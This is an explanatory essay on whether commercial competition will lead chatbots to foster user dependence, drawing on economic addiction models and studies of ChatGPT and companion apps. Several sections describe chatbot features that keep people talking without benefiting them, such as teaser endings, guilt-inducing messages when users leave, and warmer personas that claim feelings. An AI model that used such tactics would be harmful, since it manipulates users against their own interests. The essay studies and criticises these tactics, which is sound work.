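# Will market competition push conversational AI toward cultivating user dependence?

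## What is the worry, and what would count as dependence on a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that people write or talk to, built on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text). People ask chatbots to draft letters, write code and explain homework. People also talk to chatbots about a bad day, and some carry on a romance with an invented character. The companies that sell chatbots compete for users, and some of them earn more the longer people talk. The worry is that this competition will favour products that people find hard to stop using, as critics say it has in gambling and social media, and that companies will end up cultivating dependence even if nobody there intended to.

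### Two kinds of chatbot, and how they earn money

A general assistant is a chatbot sold mainly for tasks and questions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built around a lasting relationship with a character. The character remembers past conversations and brings up subjects unprompted. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) calls the depth and duration of the relationship the commercial metric of the category.

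General assistants have far more users than companion apps. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), while Character.AI had a little over 20 million monthly users that spring. The one companion product that might compare in size is Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Its operator claims about 660 million users, but Rijo notes that the figure has never been audited. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of U.S. adults used chatbots and a quarter did so almost daily. Among teenagers, the shares were 64% and 28%.

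How a product is marketed is a poor guide to how people use it. In the Pew survey, 14% of adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Britain's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship; general assistants accounted for most of that use. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion products and general assistants is not meaningful for policy. That may be right for a statute, but the distinction still matters for incentives, because a companion app has little to sell except the relationship, whereas an assistant can also win users by finishing their work sooner.

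Companies earn money from chatbots mainly through advertising, flat subscriptions, usage fees, and in-app purchases. Advertisers pay to reach users, so longer conversations give the company more ad space to sell. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee ($9.99 for Character.AI's paid tier), so an extra hour of conversation adds computing costs but no direct revenue. Usage fees, often paid by businesses or programmers, depend on how much text the model processes. In-app purchases are small payments for items such as a character's clothes. A company can combine several of these. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, an advertising pilot, and a service that lets programmers send text to its models.

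### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the worry is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies that sell chatbots compete for users.
2. A company's revenue rises with how much people use its chatbot.
3. Some features raise use without benefiting the user.
4. So companies adopt those features, and a company that holds back loses ground to its rivals.

The claim that companies compete for users is empirical and easy to accept. Whether revenue rises with use is also an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between products funded by advertising and those that charge a flat fee. Companies do treat time spent as a sign of success, though it doesn't necessarily bring in revenue. In the same announcement, OpenAI lists among its achievements that people spend four times as long with ChatGPT as with all other AI apps combined.

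The claim about features is harder to test because benefit is harder to measure than use. JCOTS lists some candidate features, including replies that end in a teaser or a follow-up question, daily login rewards, and messages that make people feel guilty for leaving. It also points out that a follow-up question can help someone learn to use the tool, so the same feature may help one user and only keep another chatting longer. It finds little population-level evidence so far that such features cause emotional harm.

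The conclusion, unlike the premises, is a prediction about how a market behaves, and it does not follow from the premises alone. A feature that keeps existing users talking may put off new ones, cost more in computing than it earns, or lead to a lawsuit. Whether it is profitable depends on what users notice and how they respond, so predicting this requires a theory of users as well as data on companies. A company could foster dependence without planning to or intending harm, by keeping whichever version of its chatbot brings people back most often.

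*Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) describes a leaked memo in which a Microsoft vice-president wrote that his team's goal for Scout, a new AI assistant, was to "make people addicted". Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, replied that this was "absolutely a non goal". Neither statement is strong evidence of Microsoft's intentions, because people in the software business often say "addicted" when they mean "keen", and a chief executive has every reason to disown the word once it has leaked. Battelle adds that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, which makes it an unlikely company to have this goal.

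The premises also don't establish dependence, because more use is not in itself dependence. In much of the public argument, people treat the two as the same.

### Heavy use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a chatbot. A novelist who spends six hours a day revising a manuscript with one, and stops when the book is done, is only a heavy user. Reliance means counting on a tool for something one would do worse without it. An accountant who has forgotten how to write spreadsheet formulas because a chatbot writes them is reliant on it. Reliance can do real harm, including loss of skill, but the accountant is not struggling to stop. Emotional attachment is a bond with the chatbot. A widower who says good night to his Replika character and would miss it if it vanished is attached to it, but he is content with twenty minutes of conversation.

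Dependence on a chatbot is use that exceeds what the person would choose in advance and that past use has made hard to reduce. An example is a student who resolves each evening to stop at eleven but is still chatting at two, and who deletes the app on Friday but reinstalls it by Sunday. Use must meet both conditions to count as dependence. A novelist who chooses to spend long hours with a chatbot is not dependent, and neither is an accountant who would find it hard to go back to working without one but has no wish to.

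Researchers constantly mix these things up. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and found that the terms dependence, addiction, overreliance and compulsive use were used more or less interchangeably. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" in a single score, so someone who has merely given up on search engines would score higher. Another study defined problematic use as plagiarism and cheating, and a third borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. A figure for the share of "dependent" users therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

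Being classed as dependent on chatbots does not always mean having lost control over using them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, asked participants how far they agreed that they find it difficult to control their use of chatbots. The median answer among those the researchers classed as dependent was 1 on a four-point scale, the lowest possible, and the median among the other participants was the same. Since at least half of the "dependent" group gave the lowest answer, the label seems more likely to mean reliance in their case.

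Psychologists also use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. In the classic theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, explores the world from it as a secure base, and suffers when separated from it (Dolan 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). Dolan reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People in those studies often found their bonds meaningful, but the studies did not show attachment in this full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Because the review covers only 12 studies, and the reviewers do not present the set as exhaustive, it shows only that little has been demonstrated so far.

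People can also grow more attached to a chatbot without becoming more dependent on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) follows up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about topics such as personal struggles and stress. After five weeks they reported more attachment but no measurable increase in dependence, though five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 people from the original study, including a comparison group that had used AI as usual. People who had stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment reported more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with the rest of life. Turning to AI to manage feelings accounted for much more of that link than how often people used it.

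This is a reason not to infer dependence from the number of minutes, although a weaker one than it first appears. Suh and colleagues adapted their questions from a problematic-use scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness. That is close to what they mean by emotional use, so some of the link may come from this overlap. Their score also excludes the question about failed attempts to cut down, which comes nearest to dependence as defined here. They left it out because another part of the survey covered something similar.

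### Why "addiction" is a contested word

Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. The closest is gambling disorder, the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, recognises as a clinical disorder. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder as a condition needing further research, while ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, already recognises both gaming disorder and gambling disorder. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times argued that it was far too early to add anything about chatbots to either manual because they had been widely available for only three years, but it urged clinicians to start asking patients about them.

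Researchers disagree about how much the missing diagnosis matters. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that the word "addiction" requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. Dongwook Yoon, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that the problem is real and growing, and that deliberate design decisions contribute to it. His team studied Reddit posts by people who could not stop thinking about a chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and saw their work or relationships suffer.

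Those posts fit a common checklist for behavioural addiction fairly well. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes its six signs: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, must increase to have the same effect, leaves them unwell when they stop, causes conflict, and returns after they quit. The posts are good evidence that something like dependence on a chatbot can happen, but they don't show how common it is, because they come only from people who chose to write about their addiction.

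A diagnosis is also a stricter test than the question about competition requires. Someone who loses forty minutes of sleep a night to a chatbot, and wishes she didn't, is not ill. But a company funded by advertising could earn more from millions of people like her than from the few whom a psychiatrist would treat.

### The terms economists use

Economists describe such cases without clinical vocabulary. Habit formation means that using a product today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. This isn't bad in itself, since people also form habits of running and reading. People have a self-control problem when they use a product more in the moment than they would have chosen beforehand. Economists call people who underestimate how often this will happen to them "naive". Dependence as defined above combines the two, because habit formation makes use hard to reduce and the self-control problem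 takes it past what the person would have chosen.

An internality is a cost that people impose on their later selves and ignore when they choose. For example, a student who chats until two in the morning is tired for an exam at nine. An externality is a cost or benefit that a choice imposes on other people, such as the sleep a roommate loses because of the conversation. The usual case for leaving buyers alone allows for externalities but not internalities, because it assumes that buyers have already weighed what a purchase will do to them. If users ignore a cost to their later selves, neither the price nor the company's revenue will reflect it. Formal models of addiction build on these ideas and disagree mainly about how well people foresee their own behaviour.

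### The case that there is little to worry about

On one view, the simplest explanation for growing chatbot use is that the product is good and getting better, and a user who opens a chatbot every day is like a customer who goes to the same baker every day. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues point out that new technologies have often set off moral panics, and they warn that a premature label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of tools with many benefits. JCOTS, which is not sympathetic to the industry, cites small, short studies in which chatbot users became less lonely, depressed or anxious.

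Competition strengthens the case, because a rival is one click away and often free. A social network holds people partly because their friends are on it, but a chatbot user can switch without needing anyone else to move. A company that pads its chatbot's answers or pleads with people to stay makes its product worse, and a competitor can win those users by doing neither. Microsoft's head of communications made roughly this pitch for Scout. In Battelle's account, he said the goal was "more time back" rather than more screen time.

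This reasoning assumes that users can tell what serves them and can easily leave. It looks sound for someone who wants a recipe or a working spreadsheet. But leaving a companion chatbot may mean giving up a character that remembers two years of conversation, and a dependent user, by definition, finds it hard to leave. Growing use also doesn't by itself show that people are well served, because a company's count of return visits would not distinguish a contented user from one who has deleted the app twice this month and come back.

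## How do economists tell an addictive product from one that people simply like?

Usage figures don't distinguish people who are happy using a product from people who keep trying and failing to stop, so economists watch how users respond to a change, such as an upcoming price rise, a few weeks without the product, or an offer to block it. Most of the theory comes from research on cigarettes, beginning with a model in which addiction is no reason to protect anyone.

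### Becker and Murphy's rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addicts, even strongly addicted ones, are usually carrying out a consistent plan that takes the future into account. Their model adds one ingredient to the ordinary theory of the consumer. A person's well-being at any moment depends on how much of a good she consumes now, c, and also on a stock of past consumption, S. Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a fraction d of it fades in each period:

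change in S = c − dS

For a harmful good such as tobacco, the stock of past consumption lowers well-being, so a heavy smoker gets less out of a given number of cigarettes than a new smoker does (tolerance). It also raises the value of one more cigarette, so someone who smoked a lot last year wants to smoke more today (reinforcement). The stock can also be good for a person, and Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions.

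Reinforcement alone doesn't make an addict in this model, because a person who plans ahead also sees the harm coming. The full price of a cigarette is its price in the shop plus the money value of the damage it will do later, and that second part rises as the stock grows. Past use therefore pulls both ways. It raises present use only if the extra desire outweighs the extra cost, which in the simplest version of the model happens when

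(σ + 2d) × u_cS > −u_SS

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, u_cS is how much past use raises the value of present use, and −u_SS is how fast the harm from each addition to the stock rises as the stock grows. So people become addicted more easily if they care little about the future, or if the effects of past use wear off quickly. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to anything that meets this condition, including work, music, television and other people.

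Becker and Murphy use steady states to explain how people get hooked. At a steady state, a person uses just enough to replace the part of the stock that fades, so nothing changes from month to month. When reinforcement is strong, a steady state can be unstable. Suppose one smoker's unstable steady state is five cigarettes a day. At exactly five, she could go on indefinitely. But a stressful month at seven builds up her stock, the larger stock makes her want eight, and her smoking climbs until it settles at, say, a pack a day. A month at three shrinks her stock, and she drifts down to nothing. They use this instability to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why a divorce or a tour of duty in Vietnam can leave someone addicted long after it is over. They also use it to explain why strong addictions end abruptly. If she is not going to smoke next month, this month's cigarettes are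 worth much less to her.

Becker and Murphy's theory implies that addicts don't need protection from their own choices. It assumes that a smoker knew from the start how her smoking would affect her later, and began because she expected it to be worthwhile overall. Critics object that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that unhappiness, for instance after a death or a divorce, often causes the addiction, and that these people would be even unhappier if somebody kept the drug from them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once the benefits sufficiently outweigh the drawbacks. A government might still tax the harm that smokers do to others. Otherwise, as Røgeberg (2020) explains in *Addiction Classics*, the theory treats addiction as rational behaviour that needs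 no more attention from policymakers than any other purchase.

If chatbot customers weighed the future harm of a habit before they signed up, a company that made its chatbot harder to give up would have to make it cheaper or better in some other way to win them. There would then be little reason to worry that competition encourages dependence.

### The same smoker with a self-control problem

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that addicts respond to future prices, which purely short-sighted addicts would not do. A smoker who plans ahead and expects cigarettes to cost more next year should start cutting down now, because each cigarette today makes it harder to smoke less later. A 1994 study by Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found this pattern in American cigarette sales. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, objected that smokers could hardly have known future prices.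 Legislatures passed only eight of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect.

Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the months between a cigarette tax rise becoming law and taking effect. They measured smoking from birth certificates, which in most states recorded whether the mother smoked and how much. Mothers smoked less in those months, before they had to pay more. New mothers are not typical smokers, but this is much better evidence that smokers look ahead.

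Looking ahead is not the same as sticking to a plan, though. Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption and changed only how the smoker weighs time. A consistent planner adds up well-being over time as

U(t) + δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …

where δ is at most one. Their smoker multiplies the whole of the future by a further factor β, which is less than one:

U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …]

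A smoker with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 discounts everything in the future by a tenth, however far off it is. Suppose a cigarette gives her 95 cents' worth of pleasure at once and does a dollar's worth of harm later. On Monday, she discounts both the pleasure and the harm of Friday's cigarette, because both lie in the future. The harm is still larger, so she resolves not to smoke. On Friday, the pleasure counts in full and the harm counts for only 90 cents, so she smokes.

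This smoker also cuts down when she hears of a coming tax, for much the same reason as the rational smoker. In principle, the two should respond differently to near and distant price rises, but Gruber and Köszegi's data were too imprecise to show this difference, so they could not distinguish between the two models.

The policy conclusions are nevertheless opposite. For a consistent planner, a tax should cover only the harm that smoking does to other people. A smoker with β below one would herself vote today for a tax that starts tomorrow. Most of the harm from smoking falls on the smoker. Gruber and Köszegi estimate this private cost from the years of life that smokers lose, and put it at about $30 a pack, about a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm to others. With a cost that large, even a mild self-control problem matters, because it leads people to ignore part of the cost.

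Since prices could not settle the question, Gruber and Köszegi looked at what people do about their own future behaviour. A nicotine patch makes it easier not to smoke, so any smoker might want one. Betting a friend that you won't smoke only adds a penalty for smoking, and someone who sticks to her plans has no use for that because she can just not smoke. Yet smokers do make these bets, and in one study participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. Smokers also misjudge whether they will quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then.

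Gruber and Köszegi doubted that the market would supply binding commitment devices (tools people use to restrict their own future choices). If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a reason to sell the antidote.

### Mistakes, milk and what could prove the theory wrong

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, go further and treat much of an addict's drug use as a mistake. They argue that experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues, such as the places where they used to take it. In an earlier version of the work, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), a cue can put a person into a "hot" state in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences. In a "cold" state, she knows this can happen and plans around it. The earlier version draws on neuroscience research that separates wanting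 a drug from liking it. In that version, Bernheim and Rangel also argue against Becker and Murphy that a rational addict would prefer a clinic that handed out the drug on request, whereas many people check into clinics because they expect cravings and want help resisting them.

Critics have also complained that hardly any evidence could count against the theory of rational addiction. Røgeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, called such theories "empirically unfalsifiable". The complaint has some merit, because Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit as a search for the right method, explain binges by adding a second stock to their model, and allow people to discount the future to any degree.

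The statistical tests have also been weak. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test to ordinary groceries and found that it classified milk, eggs and oranges as rationally addictive. Economists have since proposed a different equation that still classifies cigarettes as addictive but not milk, so the test can probably be repaired. Whether or not it is, researchers can observe whether people pay to restrict their own consumption, which a consistent planner would have no reason to do.

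### Separating liking, habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, took these ideas from cigarettes to phones, with a model that gives liking, habit and temptation each a number of its own. Let x(t) be a person's daily minutes of use in period t, and s(t) the habit stock at the start of that period. The stock changes according to

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. The value of use in a period is quadratic:

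u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

The term ξ − p is the value of the first minute of use to someone with no habit, minus the price. Because η is negative, each further minute is worth less than the one before. The parameter ζ is the strength of habit formation, or how much past use raises the value of present use. The parameter φ is the habit's direct effect on well-being, which could be good or bad.

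A person with a self-control problem values use at u when she thinks ahead, but when the moment comes, she chooses as if it were worth u + γx, where γ is the strength of the temptation. She is naive if she expects less temptation than she will feel. With no temptation and full attention to the future, the model becomes Becker and Murphy's.

Consider a man who ignores the way today's use feeds tomorrow's habit. He stops when one more minute is worth nothing to him in the moment, which gives x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η). Once his habit has stopped changing, the stock is s = ρx/(1 − ρ), and his use is

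x = (ξ − p + γ) / (−η − ζρ/(1 − ρ))

If −η = 1, ζ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and ξ − p = 80, the denominator is 0.8, and without temptation he uses the product for 80/0.8 = 100 minutes a day. Temptation of γ = 20 raises his use to 120 minutes in the first period. Those extra 20 minutes strengthen his habit, so his use rises to 122, then 123.2, and settles at (80 + 20)/0.8 = 125 minutes, 25 more than without temptation.

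A woman who feels no temptation but likes the product more than he does, so that her ξ − p is 100, also uses it for 125 minutes a day, and her habit is just as strong. Nobody could tell the two apart from their minutes alone. A company likewise couldn't tell from minutes alone whether a new version of its chatbot had raised ξ (liking), which is good for users, or γ (temptation), which isn't.

A temporary cut in use shows whether there is a habit. Suppose somebody pays the man or the woman to cut use to 75 minutes for one period. In the next three periods use is 120, 122 and then 123.2 minutes, so it stays below normal after the payment ends. If ζ were zero, use would return to normal immediately. Economists can tell the man from the woman by offering to limit their use in advance. He would welcome a limit of about 100 minutes a day, but she would turn it down.

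### The 2020 experiment

Allcott and colleagues tried both things in an experiment between March and July 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention the subject of the study. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" here includes ordinary browsing. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps before the experiment.

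To look for habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. About a third of the cut therefore remained in the first unpaid period, compared with a tenth in the worked example, so the habit in the experiment was much stronger.

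Participants predicted fairly accurately that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended, but they hardly acted on this. They had learned of the bonus three weeks before it began, and a fully forward-looking person would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. The researchers calculated that such a person would have cut use by about 16 minutes a day, but participants cut theirs by only 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. The mothers in Gruber and Köszegi's data did respond to a coming price rise, so people may plan further ahead for cigarettes than for phones, or for a permanent tax than for a three-week bonus.

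To look for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a version of Phone Dashboard that let them set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day. When a limit ran out, some people could override it at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not override it. Although setting limits was optional and unpaid, 89% at some point set limits tight enough to cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group (a 16% reduction). About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

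The researchers also asked what the limits were worth. Participants chose between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for various sums, and a few people, selected at random, got what they chose. On average, participants would forgo $4.20 to keep the limits, and 58% would forgo at least some money. They were willing to give up money for a tool that stopped them from doing what they could otherwise do for free, which is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's theory.

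There were also slight signs of naivety. People in the control group used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent average. In the model, this means participants foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation they would feel.

Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than intended. Overall well-being rose a little in the bonus group, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because of better concentration. The rise in the limit group was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. But these results cover only a few weeks of lighter use, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of heavy use.

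### How much of the use was excess?

The best-known result is that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, though the experiment did not measure this directly. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues treated this cut as the direct effect of temptation, which assumes that the limits removed all of it. They then calculated how much further use would fall in the long run as the habit also faded, much as in the worked example, and this doubled the estimate to 48 minutes.

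About half of the figure is extrapolated, so a reader who trusts only what the experiment observed would use 16%. Allcott and colleagues point out a weakness in the extrapolation. If habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. People may have grown tired of keeping to their limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. But the limits probably didn't remove all of the temptation, because people could override them, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a higher figure.

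Few people were close to the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a June 2026 policy brief on the same experiment, estimates how the excess varied from person to person. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in the working paper), more than an hour for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These estimates depend on how tight a limit people set, so they are rougher than the estimate of the average. Still, they fit what people said before the experiment, when 42% were content with how much they used their phones and about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

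Participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall, and they were willing to have an app monitor their phones for months. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the population, the estimated excess rose, but reweighting can't correct for whatever makes a person join such a study. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. The effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic went on, which is somewhat reassuring. The surveys also walked people through setting their limits, and an option buried in a menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

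Some limitations matter more when applying the result today or to other products. The study included nobody under 18. Short videos have since become far more popular, according to the brief, so the 2020 figures may not describe current social media. The model also leaves out how one person's use draws in friends. This effect would make the total excess larger on a social network, but it matters less for a chatbot that people use alone.

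### What the excess costs

Although nearly a third of use is excess, the model puts the harm at only $4.62 per person over three weeks. The loss is small because the excess minutes are nearly worth having. The researchers estimated temptation at $1.09 an hour, so the loss rises from almost nothing on the first excess minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour on the last. The average is about 55 cents an hour on 24 excess minutes a day. The three-week total is close to the $4.20 that participants were willing to forgo for the limits.

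In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues scale this up to 254 million American social media users and estimate a loss of about $20.3 billion a year. They compare it with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For a single social media platform, those estimates range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for Americans. On these numbers, overuse reduces the benefit but leaves most of it, so a product can be addictive and still leave its users better off overall.

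That seems right but incomplete. The loss is probably less certain than the surplus, because it leaves out φ, the direct effect of the habit on well-being, which the experiment couldn't measure. The true loss is larger if people lose sleep or friendships over years of heavy use, and smaller if the habit includes skills and friends they are glad to have. The surplus is also uncertain. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media benefits users when considered on its own, but has a negative net effect once the researchers include the harm to people who stay off it. Even a positive national total would not help the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

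The brief also makes a distinction that applies to single features as well as whole products. Some features are so entertaining that people would want to allow themselves more use in future, while others make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase the time people spend, but only the second should be called addictive. In the model's terms, a chatbot that gives better answers raises ξ. One that ends every reply with a teaser might raise ξ or γ, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

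### A test for any product

Economists can ask the same two questions about any product. If people cut their use for a few weeks, does it stay lower afterwards? And will they pay to have their future use limited?

Economists call a product addictive when it is both habit-forming, so that people use it less after a break, and tempting, so that they use it more than they want to and might pay to be kept away from it. A keen runner who is paid to stay at home for a month may run less afterwards, but she is happy with her habit and would not pay anyone to lock up her shoes. A hotel guest may wish that the waiter would take the pastries away, but has little habit if he then doesn't think about pastries until the next holiday. An accountant who relies on a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas might use it less after a month of writing her own, yet she would see no point in paying to be kept away from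 it. A student who deletes the chatbot app on Friday and reinstalls it on Sunday might pay for that help.

The question about payment will miss people who don't realize that they use a product more than they intend, because they see no need for a limit. Researchers should therefore also ask people to predict their use, then compare the predictions with their actual use. Adolescents may also show little demand for limits because, as the 2026 brief notes, they may not yet have a settled view of how much use is good for them. Weak sales of blocking apps don't prove that people are content with their use. Only 5% of the people in the 2020 study had been using an app to limit their phone use, but most of those who received limits in the experiment kept them to the end.

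Someone paid to stay off one chatbot for three weeks may use it less afterwards because she has switched to a rival, not because her habit has weakened. To test for habit, researchers would have to pay people to cut down on all chatbots at once, then measure their use of all of them after the payments stopped.

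## Do people become dependent on chatbots?

Some people do become dependent on chatbots, judging by their own accounts of deleting an app and reinstalling it soon afterwards. It is much harder to say how many. None of the studies below paid people to stay off chatbots or offered to limit their use, so the researchers had to look for signs of dependence in questionnaires, chat histories and forum posts. The best evidence comes from trials that assigned people to different chatbots at random. Because people in these trials didn't choose their group, if one group ends up more attached than another, the cause is either the chatbot or chance.

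### A month of talking to ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial together, and four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Each participant got a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Some had to discuss personal matters, such as what they were most grateful for. Others had to discuss impersonal ones, such as how history shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

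The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of life). Dependence scores were low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week. Most people did little more than the task required. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

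By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Both changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. A holiday or a change of season could also have caused them.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers did not assign anyone to longer conversations, so the link may not be causal. They adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, but someone who went through a breakup in the second week might still both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier at the end.

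The comparisons between randomly assigned groups gave less expected results. At the same amount of daily use, people assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were less emotionally dependent. People who used either voice were less dependent than people who typed. However, people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for only 4.4, and a voice might foster dependence by keeping people talking. Comparing the groups at equal use leaves out that effect, so it may understate the dependence associated with voice.

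*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same 981 people. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had personal conversations every day, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Impersonal conversations made almost no difference.

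Because topics were assigned at random, the conversations themselves probably caused these shifts. Shi and colleagues argue that people often come to a chatbot with a task, receive unexpected sympathy, and return for more. This resembles habit formation, but it could also be ordinary learning. Someone who finds that a new café makes good coffee will go there more often, but we would not call that dependence. The group whose preferences moved furthest towards AI scored lower on emotional dependence than the group that chose its own topics, so the paper's title overstates what the trial found.

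### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Research on drugs suggests that people can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. Bernheim and Rangel drew on this distinction between wanting and enjoying, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for it among chatbot users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with different levels of relationship-seeking behavior. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with this behavior, then added or subtracted it in different amounts. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal. Users could not easily undo this adjustment by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they could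 with a written instruction.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a 100-point scale. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. By then, people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

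Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, while the feeling of being understood declined. People who had used warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off.

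This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people want it, separately from how much they enjoy it. It is weaker evidence that their craving grew over time. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. By then they may have been answering a different question, because "finished this week" now meant finished for good. Over 90% said they had enjoyed the study, so they could have been sad that it was ending without being dependent on the chatbot.

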